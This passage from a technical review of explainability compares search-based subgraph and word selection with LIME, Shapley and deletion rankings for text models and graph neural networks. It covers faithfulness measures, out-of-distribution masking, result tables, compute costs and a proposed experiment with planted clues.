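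The usual objection is that a measure stops being good when people optimise it (Goodhart's law). To test this, Zhou and Shah tried four other measures. With the beam search's ranking, the predicted class changed after removing 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Deletion scores did slightly better at finding the single word whose removal changes the class, as they must by definition. LIME's scores also agreed better with the effects of deleting each word. On the fourth measure, a random ranking scored best, and Zhou and Shah concluded that the measure was flawed.

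They also added random noise to the rankings to test whether the search had relied on words that matter only in one particular fragment. The search's rankings got worse slightly faster than the others on some measures but remained competitive. This is a fair reply to the simplest form of the objection. But all these measures delete words from the same sentences, so odd behaviour on sentence fragments could affect all of them.

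The difference v(S) − v(N∖S) also fails to measure the benefit of choosing the right pairs. In the five-edge example, the term 4ab contributes 4 to this difference if S contains both a and b, 0 if it contains one, and −4 if it contains neither. Each edge therefore adds 4 whether or not the other is present. The redundant pair's contributions are also evenly spaced, at 3, 0 and −3. In general, if no interaction involves more than two edges, the difference is additive, and choosing the edges with the highest Shapley values maximises it for every size of S.

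At k = 3, {a, b, g} scores 6 − 3 = 3 on this measure and {a, b, c} scores 7 − 5 = 2, although {a, b, c} is the better set to keep. Lu and colleagues used the same difference to judge EiG-Search, and SeeExplainer's developers also used it. Even if a ranking scores well on this measure, a better small set may exist.

Zhou and Shah also point out that any explainer can score best on some measure, such as closeness to its own output. A method's success therefore means little without an independent reason to trust the measure.

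### Text with most of its words missing

Most faithfulness measures run the model on inputs with large parts missing, and the model may never have seen such inputs in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A word's score is the model's output for that word minus its output when a mask symbol replaces the word. But the symbol never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. The score therefore partly reflects things the model didn't learn from the data.

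A search can make this worse, because it tries hundreds of fragments and keeps the one with the most extreme output. The search may select a small set because the model's output for that fragment is abnormal.

To reduce the problem, Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every text to the training data, keeping the label and removing 50% to 95% of the words at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on masked texts improved by up to 22.9 points.

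They then compared explanation methods on both ordinary and retrained models. Each method could keep at most 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, and the results are averaged over these limits. Most methods could use up to about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. The researchers' own method runs ten local searches in parallel. Each search starts from a random set of words, tries similar sets and switches to one only when it improves the score. A simpler random search tests random sets and keeps the best.

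The table shows how many percentage points of confidence the model lost when it received only the chosen words. Negative numbers mean it became more confident.

| Dataset and model | LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ordinary | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| SNLI, retrained | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ, ordinary | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| BoolQ, retrained | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
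| Evidence Inference, ordinary | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 |
| Evidence Inference, retrained | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 |

On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, both searches found small sets that seemed to preserve all of an ordinary model's confidence. After retraining, the best sets lost about 14 points. This suggests that much of the earlier success came from unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues explain that inputs unlike a model's training data can more easily push its confidence to 0 or 1.

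Retraining reduced the advantage of searching but didn't eliminate it. Averaged over the five datasets in the main comparison, local search's lead over LIME fell from 7.3 to 5.6 points when the chosen words were kept, and from 7.9 to 5.5 points when they were removed.

Random search beat LIME in nine of the ten comparisons where the chosen words were kept. LIME uses its budget to fit a linear model and doesn't check the set it selects, whereas random search does. A hybrid method used a quarter of its budget on LIME scores and the rest on testing sets chosen using those scores, and it beat LIME in eight of the ten. So part of the benefit may come simply from checking complete sets.

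This is the best evidence here for searching, because the budgets and size limits were equal. But the search optimised the quantity that the researchers reported, and the texts had no known interactions to recover.

### Graphs with most of their edges missing

According to *GInX-Eval* (2023), the risk of unfamiliar inputs is even larger for graphs, because edges are either present or absent. In MUTAG, for example, the accepted explanation for mutagenicity is an NO2 group with two bonds. Training a GNN on whole molecules doesn't ensure that it makes meaningful predictions for two bonds on their own.

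Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, tested whether common measures give good explanations better scores. They started with the subgraph known to determine the label, then randomly removed some of its edges and added others. The further an explanation is from the known subgraph, the more confidence the model should lose in its prediction when only the explanation is kept. For a GCN on MUTAG, the rank correlation between distance and lost confidence should have been close to 1, but it was −0.28.

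Zheng and colleagues' alternative makes smaller changes. It tests removal by deleting about a tenth of the explanation's edges at random, and sufficiency by keeping the whole explanation and about nine-tenths of the other edges. Both tests ordered the explanations almost perfectly in seven of eight combinations of dataset and GNN, but reversed the order in the eighth.

However, staying close to the intact graph brings back the problem with deletion scores. Suppose we test {a, b, c} and {a, b, g} in the five-edge example by keeping each edge outside the set with probability 0.9. The average score is 8.8 for {a, b, c} and 8.97 for {a, b, g}. The second set ranks higher because c or d is almost always present anyway, although the first set scores higher alone. A test that avoids unfamiliar graphs can therefore miss the interactions that matter for a small explanation.

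*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) changes the model instead of the test. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer give edges fractional weights while they learn a mask, but most GNNs train on graphs whose edges all have weight 1. In one example, a GNN classified a graph correctly until the researchers reduced the weights of the important edges to 0.9 and the others to 0.3.

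The STORE method trains an explainer and selects the top 90% of edges. It gives these edges high random weights and the rest low ones, then trains a new GNN on both the original and the weighted graphs. It repeats the process with the top 70% and then 50%. With GCNs, explanations matched the known subgraphs better in 23 of 25 combinations of explainer and dataset. PGExplainer's AUC on MUTAG rose from 0.533 to 0.774, although results varied widely between runs.

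But STORE explains the new GNN, which agreed with the original on only 80% of predictions on MUTAG and 94% on the synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs. The proof that both models share an explanation assumes that each graph has just one correct explanation, so it doesn't cover graphs with redundant evidence like c and d.

The original GCN on MUTAG also stayed accurate when the edges in the supposed explanation had low weights and the other edges had high weights. The model may have relied on other parts of the molecule. If so, an explanation that matches the accepted chemistry isn't faithful to the model.

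### Explanations that change when repeated

Some self-explaining GNNs score every edge, then make their prediction from the graph weighted by those scores. If such a model receives its own weighted graph as input, it often chooses different edges, although one would expect it to choose the same ones.

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (May 2026), Tai, Liu and colleagues traced the change to message passing. An edge's score depends on the states of the nodes at its ends, and those states depend on messages passed along nearby edges. Weighting the edges changes the messages, which changes the scores. They propose that the model learns stable high scores for some edges and stable low scores for others, while the remaining scores depend mostly on the surrounding edges.

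They tested this on BA-2Motifs by increasing the penalty on explanation size. With weak penalties, the scores of important edges depended little on changes around them, and the model was about 95% to 97% accurate. With a penalty strength of 0.5, those scores became more sensitive to such changes, and accuracy fell to about 93%. With a strength of 1, accuracy fell to 81%, and the scores of important edges could be more sensitive than those of unimportant ones. Forcing explanations to be very small can therefore make the model less accurate and its edge scores less stable. But the size penalty here is part of the model's training, so the result doesn't apply directly to methods that explain a model that has already been trained.

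Tai and colleagues also use the instability to correct the scores. They run the explainer a second time and reduce each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed. The correction improved agreement with the known important edges for all 16 pairings of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 points of AUC. It added 4% to 6% to the running time, whereas averaging over five separately trained models added about 400%.

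The same correction could be harmful if applied to deletion scores. In the five-edge example, c has a deletion score of 0 in the full graph but 3 in the explanation {a, b, c, g}. The score changes because c is essential once d is gone. Instability can come from noise or a real interaction, and running the explainer twice doesn't distinguish them.

### Several equally good sets

If the model in the five-edge example again needs a score of 5 to predict "yes", five different sets are enough and contain no unnecessary edge:

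- {c, g} and {d, g}
- {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, g}

Every edge appears in at least one of these sets, and none appears in all five. Two of the sets, {c, g} and {a, b, d}, have no edge in common. If a search returns only {c, g}, a reader may conclude that the model didn't use a, b and d. The Shapley ranking is worse at choosing a small set, but it shows that all five edges contribute.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) points out that, for GNNs that explain themselves, subgraphs that preserve a prediction aren't unique and can be counter-intuitive. Camburu adds that methods that find sufficient sets and methods that divide credit implicitly aim at different kinds of correct explanation.

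Forbidding each chosen edge in turn and searching again can reveal alternative sets. With k = 3, forbidding c in {a, b, c} leads to {a, b, d}, which also scores 7, while forbidding a or b lowers the best score to 5, so only c can be replaced without lowering the score. This takes k extra searches, but it would tell readers much more than a single set. Hase and colleagues' ten parallel searches already produce several candidate sets, which one could compare instead of keeping only the best.

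Explanations can also differ between runs because of the explanation method itself. Lu and colleagues note that methods that train a second model can vary between runs on the same graph. If the different sets score equally well, they are probably real alternatives, but if their scores differ, at least one run failed to find the best set.

Equally good sets also complicate tests with known answers. If {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are equally good, a test that lists only {a, b, c} as correct would penalise a method for finding {a, b, d}.

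### The cost in model runs

The table compares how many model runs each method needs to explain one graph with 30 edges. For methods with a fixed size limit, the limit is six edges.

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Deleting each edge | 31 |
| EiG-Search | under 100 |
| Forward greedy search | 165 |
| Backward greedy search | 444 |
| Beam search, width 5 | at most 705 |
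| Surrogate, using ProxySPEX's formula | about 290 to 1,180 |
| Local search with Hase and colleagues' budget | about 1,000 |
| SubgraphX, first path only | about 48,000 |
| Trying every set of six | 593,775 |

At this scale, a greedy search takes only a few times as many model runs as deletion, so computation is a weak reason to avoid it. The table leaves out PGExplainer and L2X, which must first train on many examples. It also leaves out proofs, because a single verifier query can take far longer than a model run.

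GPT-2 Small has 32,000 component edges. A forward greedy search for a circuit of 1,000 of them would need about 31.5 million runs per prompt, while attribution patching needs three passes. At this scale, the realistic alternatives to ranking are joint mask training and searching within a shortlist.

### Planted clues and human readers

Researchers who control what a model has to learn can test explanations against evidence the search couldn't use. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels, then added to each review a clue that revealed its label, so a classifier could be accurate only by using the clues. For k clue words, the table shows the share that appeared among the k top-ranked words.

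| Clue | Beam search | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word added, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One word added, one class only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentence added, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Sentence added, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Common words replaced, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Common words replaced, one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

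The beam search had a clear advantage in only one of the six tests, fewer than its results on comprehensiveness and sufficiency would suggest. Zhou and Shah explain that this test suits those two measures because only one class has the added sentence, so removing it turns the review into a typical example of the other class. When both classes contain clues, removing one class's clue doesn't create the other's.

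The tests barely measure synergy, because a single added word is enough on its own and replaced words often repeat the same clue. They also count every repeated clue as correct, even if the model needs only one. Camburu developed a different kind of test, using models designed to partly reveal which features they relied on, and applied it to three popular explanation methods.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) suggests another measure that ordinary explainers don't optimise. It trains a GNN to focus on the parts an explanation selects, then checks whether the GNN does better on graphs unlike its training data. Known correct explanations improved performance on every dataset and split tested. But this measures whether the explanation identifies the real causes of the label, which may not be what the original model used.

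Zhou and Shah think explanations should ultimately be judged by whether they help people notice that a model relies on a misleading clue, check the model for unfairness or make better decisions with it. They cite recent studies that cast doubt on whether explanations do any of these things. No study seems to have compared rankings with jointly chosen sets of the same size by giving people one or the other.

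### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use data with known interactions. Researchers could assign random labels to texts or graphs, then plant a few clues that determine the label in combination. Some clues would matter only together, some would substitute for each other and some would contribute independently. The researchers could vary the strength of the interactions from zero up. They should include masked examples in the training data so that the model is familiar with small sets of features.

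Researchers would then need to check what the model learned, because a model can solve a task without learning the interaction its designers had in mind. With five planted clues, they could measure all 32 combinations and find every best set exactly.

Every method would have the same removal rule, size limit and maximum number of runs, perhaps 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, including the runs used to compute scores. The comparison should include deletion, estimated Shapley values, a surrogate with interactions, greedy search in both directions, local search and random search. It should also include a ranking that uses some of its runs to check complete sets, to separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of modelling combinations.

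The researchers would count a result as correct if it matched any of the best sets. To get a measure that no method had optimised, they could copy the chosen parts into new, complete inputs from another class and record how often the prediction changed to the class the parts came from. They could also show people the chosen parts and ask them to predict the model's answers on new inputs.

If combinations give better explanations, the methods that choose them should do about as well as rankings when there are no interactions, and better as the interactions grow. This advantage should also appear on the copied parts and with human readers. If it appears only on masked inputs, the methods are probably exploiting the removal rule.
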